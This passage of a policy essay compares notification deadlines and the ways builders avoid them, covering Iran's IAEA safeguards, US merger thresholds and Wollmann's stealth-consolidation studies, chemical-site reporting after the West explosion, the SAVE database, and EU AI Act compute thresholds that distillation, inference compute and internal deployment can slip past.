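The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Inspectors returned on 1 June, but only to the Bushehr power plant, where they also examined updated design questionnaires for the three reactor units. This part of the system therefore still worked at a site where Iran allowed it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) repeats that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, only Iran does not apply the modified code.

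Six days later the Board adopted a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution, which has the same title as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally and was legally obliged to apply the modified code. The EU (2026) took the same position in a statement to the Board in September.

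On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral, the first in 20 years, to Iran's failure to cooperate with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The disagreement over deadlines was not the main reason.

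Iran had also widened its argument in February, telling the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. In November Iran repeated its position, citing the American president's threats against its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also promised to resume its obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed, and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, stressing that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

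The risk of attack is a more serious objection to early notice than the one about ratification. Design information includes a facility's location and layout, and a state that expects to be bombed has reason to keep both secret for as long as possible. The modified code can lengthen the period of exposure by years. But foreign intelligence services knew about Fordow in 2009 despite Iran's secrecy, and an undeclared plant also gives other governments reason to suspect that it is meant for weapons. The objection may justify stricter handling of the plans, or having the agency examine them at a place the state chooses, as the agency offered for Isfahan, but it does not justify telling the agency nothing.

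At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi told the meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. By then, the Isfahan plant had been on the agency's list of declared facilities for more than seventeen months.

### Deadlines tied to use, construction and decision

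First use is usually the easiest of these dates to establish, because uranium arrives in weighed and recorded containers and inspectors may find traces of it years later. But if notice is due only then, a builder can lawfully complete almost the whole facility in secret.

If notice is due when a government decides to build, the authority learns of the plan early enough to influence the design, but the decision may leave no trace outside a government office. Officials might approve a feasibility study, a budget and a construction contract in successive years, then claim that only the contract was the decision. The authority could look for orders of special equipment or signed plans, but the builder holds most of those records. Disputes over when the decision was made can last a long time even when satellites have photographed the site, as happened with Fordow.

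Outsiders can often see when construction starts, although they may mistake its purpose. The IAEA's model text makes use of this by setting several deadlines for the same facility. A state that hides its decision to build still owes a completed questionnaire 180 days before construction. If inspectors find foundations but have no questionnaire, they can establish a breach without knowing when the state made its decision. They must still show that the foundations belong to a nuclear facility.

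The other regimes make the same choice between early notice and a date that is easy to prove.

| Regime | What the deadline is tied to | What the builder can finish before notice is due | Evidence of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, modified code | Decision to build or to authorise building | Studies and early plans | Orders, budgets and contracts |
| Nuclear, original code | First nuclear material, less 180 days | Nearly the whole facility | Deliveries and traces of material |
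| Schedule 1 chemicals | Start of operations, less 180 days (start of production, less 200 days, for American companies) | Much or all of the plant | Production records |
| Quebec biometrics | Entry into service, less 60 days | The database and the cameras | System logs |
| EU AI Act | Builder's knowledge that the model meets or will meet the condition, plus two weeks | Anything from nothing to the whole model | Computing estimates and hardware bookings |

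The AI Act's deadline is most like the modified nuclear code, because both depend on what people inside an organisation knew or decided. A company that wants more time has a reason to delay its computing estimate, just as a government has a reason to call its project a study. The European Commission reduces the problem by telling developers to make the estimate before training starts. A second deadline tied to the start of training would reduce it further, since the computers record when a large run begins.

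Quebec and the Chemical Weapons Convention set the deadline for notice by counting back from when use begins, which avoids disputes about intentions. The drawbacks of this approach are smaller for a database than for a reactor or a chemical plant, because a company can delete a database in an afternoon.

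## Staying below or outside the trigger

A builder can sometimes arrange a project so that it owes no notice and therefore faces no deadline. The arrangement may be plainly lawful, or lawful only if a court accepts the builder's reading of the rule. The best-measured examples come from merger control. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. Companies have found ways around that duty for decades, and economists have studied what they do when they avoid notifying.

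### Four kinds of avoidance

The first kind of avoidance is staying just under the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that companies may price a merger just below the threshold even expressly to avoid giving notice. The American anti-avoidance rule seems to conflict with this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), the agencies must disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. But if the price is genuine, the deal is below the threshold in substance too, so the law firm's reading looks right for such deals.

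A builder can also split one project into several. In March 2016 Toshiba needed to book the proceeds from selling its medical-equipment business by the 31st, when its financial year ended. That left the buyer, Canon, too little time to file and receive clearance. Canon therefore paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and a set of options, while a new holding company took the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon filed later and exercised the options in December. The agencies argued that Canon had already bought the business in March, because from then on it bore the risk of any loss. In 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price. Although Canon did file, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an arrangement that delays a notice like one that avoids it altogether.

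The third way to stay outside a trigger is to describe the function differently, as Metro did when it argued that recognising a thief does not verify an identity. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and many of its engineers. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition, so the companies did not file a merger notification. In March 2026 two senators asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this structure to escape scrutiny. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer argues that the deal had economic substance because Groq stayed in business and could license the same technology to others. That is a plausible legal defence, but the agencies got no advance notice of a deal far above the size at which an ordinary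 purchase must be reported.

The European Commission considers what an AI model can do when deciding whether it is general-purpose, which makes it difficult to avoid that classification by relabelling the model. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it produces text. But a chatbot sold as a transcription tool would still count as general-purpose, because it can competently do many other things.

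Finally, a builder can avoid notification by using a place, owner or stage that the rules exempt. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in an American company, Koppers, just under the $15 million notification threshold at the time. It then bought more through a new partnership. No partner held half, so under the rules the partnership had no parent company whose size would count. The agencies called the partnership a device for avoidance, and Beazer paid $760,000 in 1992. The economist Thomas Wollmann writes on his website that notification requirements are still especially low for acquisitions backed by private equity, because of how the rules treat investment funds. For AI, the most important exempt stage may be when a company uses a model only internally.

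### The American threshold change

In 2000 Congress raised the threshold for reporting a merger from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. It did not change the legal test for a harmful merger. Companies planning a $30 million merger no longer had to notify the authorities, but the merger could still be illegal.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure what the notices had been doing. He compared "newly exempt" mergers, which had required notice only before 2001, with "never-exempt" ones, which were large enough to require it throughout. Within each group he separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, from all others. His estimate is a difference between two differences:

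effect = (change in competitor mergers − change in other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (the same difference among never-exempt deals)

An economic boom should raise all four numbers, and a trend toward buying competitors should affect large deals as well as small ones, so subtracting removes the effects of both.

Notices fell by 70%, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, while never-exempt deals showed no such pattern. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, estimates the increase at about 324 competitor mergers a year. The result barely changed when he left out software companies or dropped all deals above $150 million because they might be a poor comparison group. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust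 laws* (2019), the extra mergers brought more than $50 billion of output under combined ownership in ten years.

The fall in investigations is unsurprising, since agencies seldom investigate deals they do not know about. The rise in mergers between competitors is more informative. Before the change, the agencies had blocked an average of only 13 mergers a year, of all sizes. They more often forced companies to restructure a deal than to abandon it, but 13 blocked deals still could not account for 324 new ones. Most of the new mergers must have been ones that companies would not have proposed if they had expected the agencies to review them.

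Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted Wollmann's finding about merger activity but objected to the conclusions people drew from it. Wollmann's study sorted companies by standard industry codes, which can be a hundred times wider than the market two firms compete in. It could not show that the new mergers harmed anyone, and it did not weigh any harm against the savings in paperwork. Wollmann had acknowledged the last two limits.

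### What later studies add

Wollmann's study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of Stapp's objection, because dialysis patients need several treatments a week and use clinics near home, so the local market is easy to identify. A market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, far below any threshold. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which required notice. The FTC made the buyer sell clinics in up to 90% of the notified purchases that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but almost never did so when such a purchase was exempt, even if the buyer gained a monopoly.

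Patients did worse after the exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition. Their survival rate fell two percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $10 million. That cost covers only the agencies, but the companies' own paperwork would have to cost about $2.1 billion to outweigh the benefits.

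The 2019 study did not test whether companies lowered their prices to get under the threshold. Wollmann thought the law forbade this, and buyers' preference for round numbers would have made it hard to detect, since 293 deals in the data were worth exactly $50 million. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, did find it, with about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. Their 2021 summary of the same title, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the cluster moved each year as the threshold rose. Hotel and real-estate deals, which never require notice, showed no cluster. This pattern is hard to explain unless companies were avoiding the notice requirement.

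Unreported deals can do harm even when companies do not deliberately stay under the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied takeovers of publicly listed companies, whose prices are difficult to manipulate, and found no clustering just below the reporting threshold. The merged companies still cut research spending and patenting more after unreported deals than after reported ones of nearly the same size. The cuts were deeper when the buyer had not yet been through a reported merger. One explanation is that a company behaves better once the agencies know it and may be watching, although buyers that have filed before may also differ in other ways.

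Exemption also led companies to disclose less publicly. A company that doesn't have to give notice has a reason to avoid attracting attention in other ways. The 2019 study had to leave out the roughly 60% of mergers whose prices are not published. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that mergers between competitors also rose among these deals after 2001, and that undisclosed prices became much more common.

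The evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports signs of similar consolidation in many other countries that relaxed their rules. But Weichselbaumer found that competition in German procurement auctions fell more after mergers that the national authority had reviewed than after mergers below the threshold. The pattern reversed when the two companies had bid in the auctions before merging. This suggests that review helps where the companies' overlap is visible, but may miss harm that nobody can foresee. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the American change with more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, though the effects differed greatly between services and manufacturing.

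### From mergers to building

Notice of a merger and notice of building solve the same problem, which is that merged companies and finished plants are both hard to take apart. Before 1976, companies could merge quickly and quietly, then draw out the litigation. The government's challenge to El Paso Natural Gas's pipeline merger lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Both kinds of law also use size as a proxy, which can fail. A dialysis clinic, for example, is small in dollars but may be the only competitor in town.

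The comparison with merger control is weaker on deterrence. A company proposing a merger expects the agencies to examine the market and possibly stop the deal during the standstill. A developer notifying the European Commission of an AI model faces no standstill, so it has less to fear from the notice itself, though it may still want to avoid the safety duties that come with it. Quebec's biometric rules are closer to merger control, because Quebec's privacy commission can forbid a system before its launch.

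A buyer who avoids notification by agreeing a price of $49 million instead of $51 million gives up almost nothing, whereas a developer who stops training early gives up some capability, unless it can regain that capability another way. Too few models are near the EU threshold for a statistician to detect the kind of clustering that data on thousands of mergers revealed.

### Capability that training compute misses

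Developers have other ways to make models more capable, and they use them mostly because they are cheaper or work better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much several of them improve capability.

| Route | Estimated effect | What the EU total includes |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training, for example by enlarging a model already trained | 20% to 76% less training compute | The compute used, not the compute saved |
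| Learning from a larger model | Up to about ten times less | The generation of private training text, not the larger model's own training |
| Further training after the main run | A gain of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | All of it, if the same company does it |
| More computation at the time of use | About a hundred times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per use | Nothing |

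These figures are rough, and are better read as orders of magnitude than as conversion rates. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and most of the experiments predate the models of 2026.

Training becomes more efficient every year, so a given ability takes less compute to reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on computing power. A model trained next year with better methods may match one that required notice this year without requiring notice itself, even if its developer isn't trying to avoid the rule.

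Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling (2025)* describes how the smaller model can keep much of the larger one's performance. If distillation reduces the training compute needed by a factor of ten, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The authority would probably already know about the larger model, but it might not know that another company now had a similar one small enough to run on private hardware.

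European rules cover further training better than the other routes, because they count every operation by the original developer. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a large improvement may barely raise the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes training a model to reason at length before answering as needing very little compute for the performance it adds. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that fine-tuning mostly adjusts the abilities a model already has, but that view looks dated for this kind of training. Caputo (2025) concludes more broadly that rules built on tracking the main training run will become less effective as companies shift their effort elsewhere.

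A model given more computation when it is used (at inference) can work longer on a question, or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training (2026)* gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly. It finds that none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to inference.

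The extra computation adds to the cost of every answer, which limits who will use this route. If an answer normally costs one cent, a hundredfold to thousandfold increase brings it to between $1 and $10. That would be unaffordable for a free chatbot with millions of users, but trivial for someone with a few valuable problems, such as a research group or an attacker looking for a software flaw. The benefit of extra computation may also have a ceiling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)* reported that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, and doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more computation. It added that researchers could raise such ceilings with enough work, so regulators can't safely rely on them.

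### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Some of these internal models help build their successors, one of the uses that most worries safety researchers.

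It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that a company keeps to itself. For general-purpose models, the Act applies to companies that place them "on the market" in the Union, which seems to mean selling or releasing them. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a company that doesn't sell or release its model does not have to give notice.

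One of Pistillo's two arguments against that reading is that "placing on the market" could include supplying a model for use in the company's own business. The Commission's guidelines offer some support, since their examples include a model used for internal processes. But Pistillo admits that this interpretation stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

The stronger argument that the Act covers internal models relies on its treatment of AI systems, meaning models combined with the software, tools and permissions that let them do work. The Act covers a system once a company puts it "into service", which can include the company's own use. A recital says a model should count as being on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since a model without tools is of little use to its owner, most internal models would be covered.

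That recital makes an exception for a model that a company uses only internally, as long as the work is not essential to what the company supplies to others and does not affect people's rights. A company could hardly claim the exception for a model it uses to run its paid service or to choose between job applicants. A model that only helps design the next model is a difficult case. The company would call this internal research, and the Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. An official could answer that the next model is itself a product, and that designing it is essential to selling it.

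When staff use a model widely in commercial work, Pistillo's argument based on AI systems seems better than the plain reading. It seems much less certain when they use the model only for research. It is also more doubtful if the developer confines the model to offices outside the Union, because the rules refer to markets and use in the Union.

The uncertainty makes the Commission less likely to get the early notice it wants. A company can argue that it need not notify the Commission yet because it has not decided whether to release the model. If it later releases the model, the notice may arrive after months of internal use, too late for the Commission to affect that use.

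### Remedies and their costs

Regulators usually counter splitting by adding the parts together. The American agencies count shares a buyer already owns along with those it is about to buy, much as the chemical rules add up a year's batches. In AI, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model, so a company cannot restart the count by renaming the model. Training split between separate companies can still escape the count. Closing that gap would mean including the training of all the earlier models a model was built from, and a small firm making a minor change to someone else's model could then owe a notice based on figures it cannot obtain.

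Lawmakers could also count the computation a developer saves. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting savings of up to tenfold for models that learn from other models, so that 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might count as 2 × 10²⁵. This would catch capable small models, but also many harmless ones made to run on phones. Counting inference would be even harder, because nobody knows before release how much computation customers will use, and the total may remain unknown if people run the model on their own machines.

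A general ban on avoidance works poorly here. FTC staff have said the test is whether a structure's benefit comes from avoiding or delaying the notice. Canon failed that test, but a developer that distils a model to make it cheaper to run would easily pass, because the saving doesn't come from avoiding or delaying the notice.

Designation does not depend on anyone's motive, but the authority has to know about the capability first. American agencies have always had the power to challenge exempt mergers, but they almost never used it in dialysis. China's regulator has used such a power. Mondaq's *Driving uncertainty* reports that the regulator ordered companies to undo one pharmaceutical merger six years after they had completed it. Companies below a threshold therefore cannot be sure they are safe. Courts may also limit the power. From 2021, the European Commission encouraged national authorities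 to refer small mergers to it, until the Illumina judgment invalidated referrals from states that could not review the merger themselves. The Commission then withdrew its guidance, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Predictably Uncertain* (2025). If a model were used only inside one company, the authority would need a leak, an inspection or the developer's own disclosure to learn about it.

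Changing what the law measures can work better than changing the threshold. Chambers' *Small fish tight net* recounts that Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp escaped German review because WhatsApp earned so little in Germany, and that in 2017 Germany added a trigger based on the price of the deal. The equivalent for AI is a trigger based on capability tests. It would cover distillation, further training and extra inference, if the testers give the model as much computation as a determined user would. But the tests can only be run after training, and a developer that runs them itself has an interest in low scores. The compute threshold could still trigger a first notice, and the capability tests could trigger a second before the model is first used.

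Updating a threshold keeps it suited to its purpose but does little to prevent avoidance. France left its merger thresholds unchanged for more than 20 years before a recent bill raised them, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The American threshold now rises every year, and the cluster of deals beneath it moves up too. For AI, a threshold low enough to catch distilled models would also cover many ordinary ones.

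Triggers based on the company avoid most of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models. A covered developer could be required to give notice of plans to train, distil or spend more on inference, even if it did not plan to release anything. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. Merger control also uses company-based triggers. Since 2021, the FTC has required companies that pursued anticompetitive mergers to seek its approval for later deals in the same markets for at least ten years. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that buyers did less harm after a reported merger, which gives some reason to think that attention to a company can outlast a single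 filing.

The drawback of a company trigger is that the authority must decide which companies are large and what belongs to each of them. Beazer's partnership and the private-equity funds show how owners can exploit such definitions. A company trigger also misses newcomers, such as a firm with 30 employees that distils a capable model from a competitor's. A compute threshold might miss that firm too, but it would catch a newcomer that trained a very large model from scratch, so there is a good case for keeping both triggers.

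## Filing late, filing falsely or not filing

A company that prices a merger just below a threshold can argue that it owed no notice. Other builders clearly owe one but file late, get the figures wrong or never file. Officials can correct a late or inaccurate form, but a builder that never files isn't in their records, so officials have to find it some other way. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme provides unusually good evidence on this problem because government auditors examined the programme repeatedly between 2012 and 2026.

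### A form due after the chemicals arrive

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the programme in 2007 to keep terrorists from releasing, stealing or sabotaging dangerous chemicals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how it worked in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). DHS listed 322 "chemicals of interest" and gave each a threshold. A site had to report if it held at least 10,000 pounds of butane, which is flammable, or 15 pounds of oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The list also set minimum concentrations of 1% for butane and 0.09% for oxygen difluoride.

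Once a site acquired enough of a chemical to reach that chemical's threshold, it had 60 days to complete an online form called the Top-Screen, which covered the site's name, its location, and the chemicals and quantities it held. The form was therefore not strictly a prior notice.

Software then sorted the sites by risk. About 80% had no further duties after this first screening. The others had to assess their weaknesses, and those that DHS confirmed as high-risk had to write a security plan meeting 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. By 2015 about 37,000 sites had filed a Top-Screen, and DHS classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk.

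### The fertilizer store at West

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a Texas city of 2,800 people. About 20 minutes after the first report, ammonium nitrate in the company's storage building exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), the blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, including a nursing home and three schools.

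The building held 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, of which about 30 tons detonated. Another 100 tons were in a railcar. The reporting threshold for fertilizer was 2,000 pounds, so even the lowest estimate of the stock in the building, 80,000 pounds, was 40 times the threshold. Claims Journal (2013) gave the threshold as 400 pounds, but that figure applied to ammonium nitrate mixed with enough combustible material to make an explosive.

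Yet DHS had never received a Top-Screen from the company. The department relied on companies to report themselves and did not investigate sites that had filed nothing. "We know what we know," a DHS spokesman said. DHS could make spot inspections but had only a "small number" of field auditors, according to a Reuters report published by Truthdig as *Texas Plant Had 270 Tons of Explosive Material, Was Not Being Monitored*.

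The owners' reasons for not filing are unclear, but they were probably not hiding the stock. In 2012 the company reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the Environmental Protection Agency and the state of Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. It may not have known about the DHS form, or may have assumed its other filings were enough. DHS, which was responsible for keeping the fertilizer from terrorists, had no record of the site.

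A Top-Screen might not have prevented the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the construction of the storage bins and the lack of sprinklers plausibly contributed to it, and that the volunteer firefighters probably did not know the fertilizer could detonate. An inspector concerned with terrorism might have checked the fence but not the bins. But in May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, which makes the missing security plan more relevant.

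### Missing sites and wrong distances

In 2013 DHS compared its list of sites with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 that seemed not to have filed a Top-Screen. Of these, 1,571 replied that they had already filed. DHS had written to them by mistake because the two agencies recorded sites differently, and staff had to compare spreadsheets by hand. Another 361 claimed an exemption, and 374 had closed, changed hands, not replied or not filed for some other reason. The remaining 1,056 had to file.

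By April 2015, DHS had classified only 24 of those 1,056 sites as high-risk, about one for every 140 letters, and was still assessing 44 others. Officials concluded that such comparisons turned up few dangerous sites and began looking for better methods. That conclusion is reasonable for sites the EPA knew about, but the comparison could not show how many dangerous sites were missing from both lists.

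The records on ammonium nitrate were also incomplete. DHS's database listed 1,345 sites in 47 states but lacked many that appeared in Texas and Alabama records, according to PublicSource's *Federal regulations for ammonium nitrate found lacking*. Some of the missing sites may not have broken the rules. GAO's *Chemical Safety One Year After Explosion in West, TX* (2014) points out that agencies collect these data for different purposes, so their counts may differ.

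Sites that did file often got an important figure wrong. A site with a toxic chemical had to calculate its "distance of concern", how far a poisonous cloud could travel and still cause serious injury or death. GAO checked a random sample of filings from 2007 to 2015. It estimated that 44% of such sites, more than 2,700 out of about 6,400, had misreported the distance. In one example, a site reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was 2.4 miles. Since DHS used the distance to estimate how many people might die, the error matters more than it seems:

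area at 0.9 miles = π × 0.9² ≈ 2.5 square miles

area at 2.4 miles = π × 2.4² ≈ 18 square miles

The site's mistake left out six-sevenths of the area at risk. GAO's estimate covers wrong distances, not sites wrongly excluded from the high-risk class, and many of the errors may have been honest. But DHS did not verify figures from sites it had not classed as high-risk for a toxic release, so it was least likely to notice errors that made a site look safe. By 2018, DHS had added a check on self-reported data, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018).

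A site that filed an accurate form could still wait years for DHS to approve its security plan. In April 2013, the month of the explosion at West, GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to approve the plans it already had. DHS then sped up its reviews, and two years later it had about 900 plans left, enough for nine to 12 months' work. But of the first 69 sites that DHS inspected after approving their plans, 34 had missed at least one deadline for a promised security measure.

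### After the programme lapsed

The programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites when Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that then ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites, enforce their security plans or require them to report their chemicals, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

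Four months later CISA estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. CISA could only estimate the number because those sites no longer had to file. It had also stopped checking chemical workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it estimated that companies had to consider about 36,000 employees for access without that check in the same four months. Earlier checks of about 500,000 people had found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, checking the 36,000 employees would have found about one person on the watchlist.

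Congress had still not revived the programme when GAO published *Chemical Security* in September 2026. CISA's chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. CISA still offers advice and training to companies that want them, but has cut most site visits. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, so the size of the harm is unknown. GAO recommended giving companies a voluntary way to have their workers checked against the watchlist, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

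The auditors also asked for the data CISA had collected under the programme, but CISA no longer kept it in a form they could review. If Congress revived the duty to file, officials might have to rebuild much of their knowledge of the sites.

### A federal database launched before its notice

Governments also fail to give notice of their own projects. The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to publish a notice when it creates or revises a "system of records", a collection of information about people. The notice must describe who the system covers, what it contains, how the agency will use it and where the information comes from. Before any new use, the agency must give at least 30 days' notice and invite comments. It must also inform Congress, but it does not need anyone's approval.

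State and local agencies have used SAVE, a DHS system, since the 1980s to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. The expanded system added records of US-born citizens, drew on Social Security data and let officials check many people at once.

| Date | Days from launch | What happened |
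|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | −58 | President Trump signed the order |
| 22 April 2025 | −30 | Last day to give 30 days' notice |
| 15 May 2025 | −7 | DHS and the Social Security Administration agreed to share data |
| 22 May 2025 | 0 | DHS launched the expanded system |
| 31 October 2025 | 162 | DHS published its notice |
| 12 November 2025 | 174 | The Social Security Administration published its notice |
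| 22 June 2026 | 396 | A district court set aside the expansion and the notices |
| 25 September 2026 | 491 | The Supreme Court let the system operate during the appeal |

DHS had published at least eight earlier notices for SAVE, so it knew the procedure. In internal reviews in July and September 2025, it described the expansion as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, as the district judge recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026). When DHS finally published a notice, it put the changes into effect at once. It accepted comments until 1 December, the day new uses of the data would automatically take effect, so the comments had little chance of changing anything.

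Earlier public comments might have drawn attention to a problem with the data. People who become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its records can wrongly show them as foreigners. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. However, DHS's own reviews had already warned of false results, so comments might not have stopped the launch.

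DHS had announced the expansion publicly, but the law was difficult to enforce. The Privacy Act creates no regulator that can forbid a database before its launch, as Quebec's privacy commission can, so the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had to sue. In November 2025 the judge found that the groups had not shown irreparable harm and refused to pause the system. She ruled in their favour seven months later, after states had run their voter rolls through SAVE and some citizens had wrongly lost their registrations.

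The government asked for a stay, which would let it keep using the system during its appeal. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security stressed that states needed SAVE before the November election. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused the stay on 4 September in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. Three weeks later the Supreme Court granted the stay by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026).

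The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) relies on a 1996 law that forbids any agency to "in any way restrict" others from sending citizenship information to DHS. The court thought this law probably overrides the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure. That argument works better against a ban on sharing data than against a duty to announce the sharing 30 days ahead, which only delays it. The government could answer that a delay is also a restriction. The stay lets SAVE operate despite the late notice, but it is not a final decision in the case.

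### How authorities find undeclared capability

An authority can look for missing builders in several ways, and each fails in different cases.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching other registers | Builders that filed elsewhere | Builders on no register |
| Trade records and supplier reports | Purchases of materials or equipment | Resales, smuggling and home-made supplies |
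| Inspections | False descriptions and hidden equipment | Sites that inspectors have no reason to visit |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate lies | Breaches that staff do not recognise |

Matching agencies' records would have been enough at West, because the company had reported its stock to the EPA. Matching is also fairly cheap, and would be cheaper if agencies gave each site the same identification number. A shared number would have kept DHS from writing to more than 1,500 companies that had already filed.

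Supplier reports can reveal a builder that files nothing. In 2007 Congress told DHS to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate and make the sellers keep records. DHS proposed a rule in August 2011 but had not put it into effect by July 2015. The sellers' records could have led officials to the West company, which had bought the 100 tons in the railcar. Insurers may also have useful information. One had dropped the company a few years before the explosion because it had not dealt with safety problems the insurer had found in its surveys.

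The chemical security inspectors mainly visited sites that had already filed and that DHS had classed as high-risk. Such visits are good for checking whether a form is accurate, but they seldom reveal an undeclared site. International nuclear inspectors can sometimes find one if other information points them to it, as in Iran, where they found uranium traces at undeclared sites.

DHS also set up a hotline for reporting sites that had not filed. A whistleblower can reveal information that no register contains, such as a second set of accounts. But employees must know that their company has to file a notice and believe that they won't lose their jobs for reporting it. If a secret laboratory has only a few loyal staff, they may never report it. An authority does best by combining methods, for example using purchase records to decide where to send its inspectors.

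### Reports from the suppliers of computing power

An AI developer that does not declare a large training run still has to rent or buy thousands of chips, and a company that rents them out could report the run instead. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of having reason to believe it had taken place.

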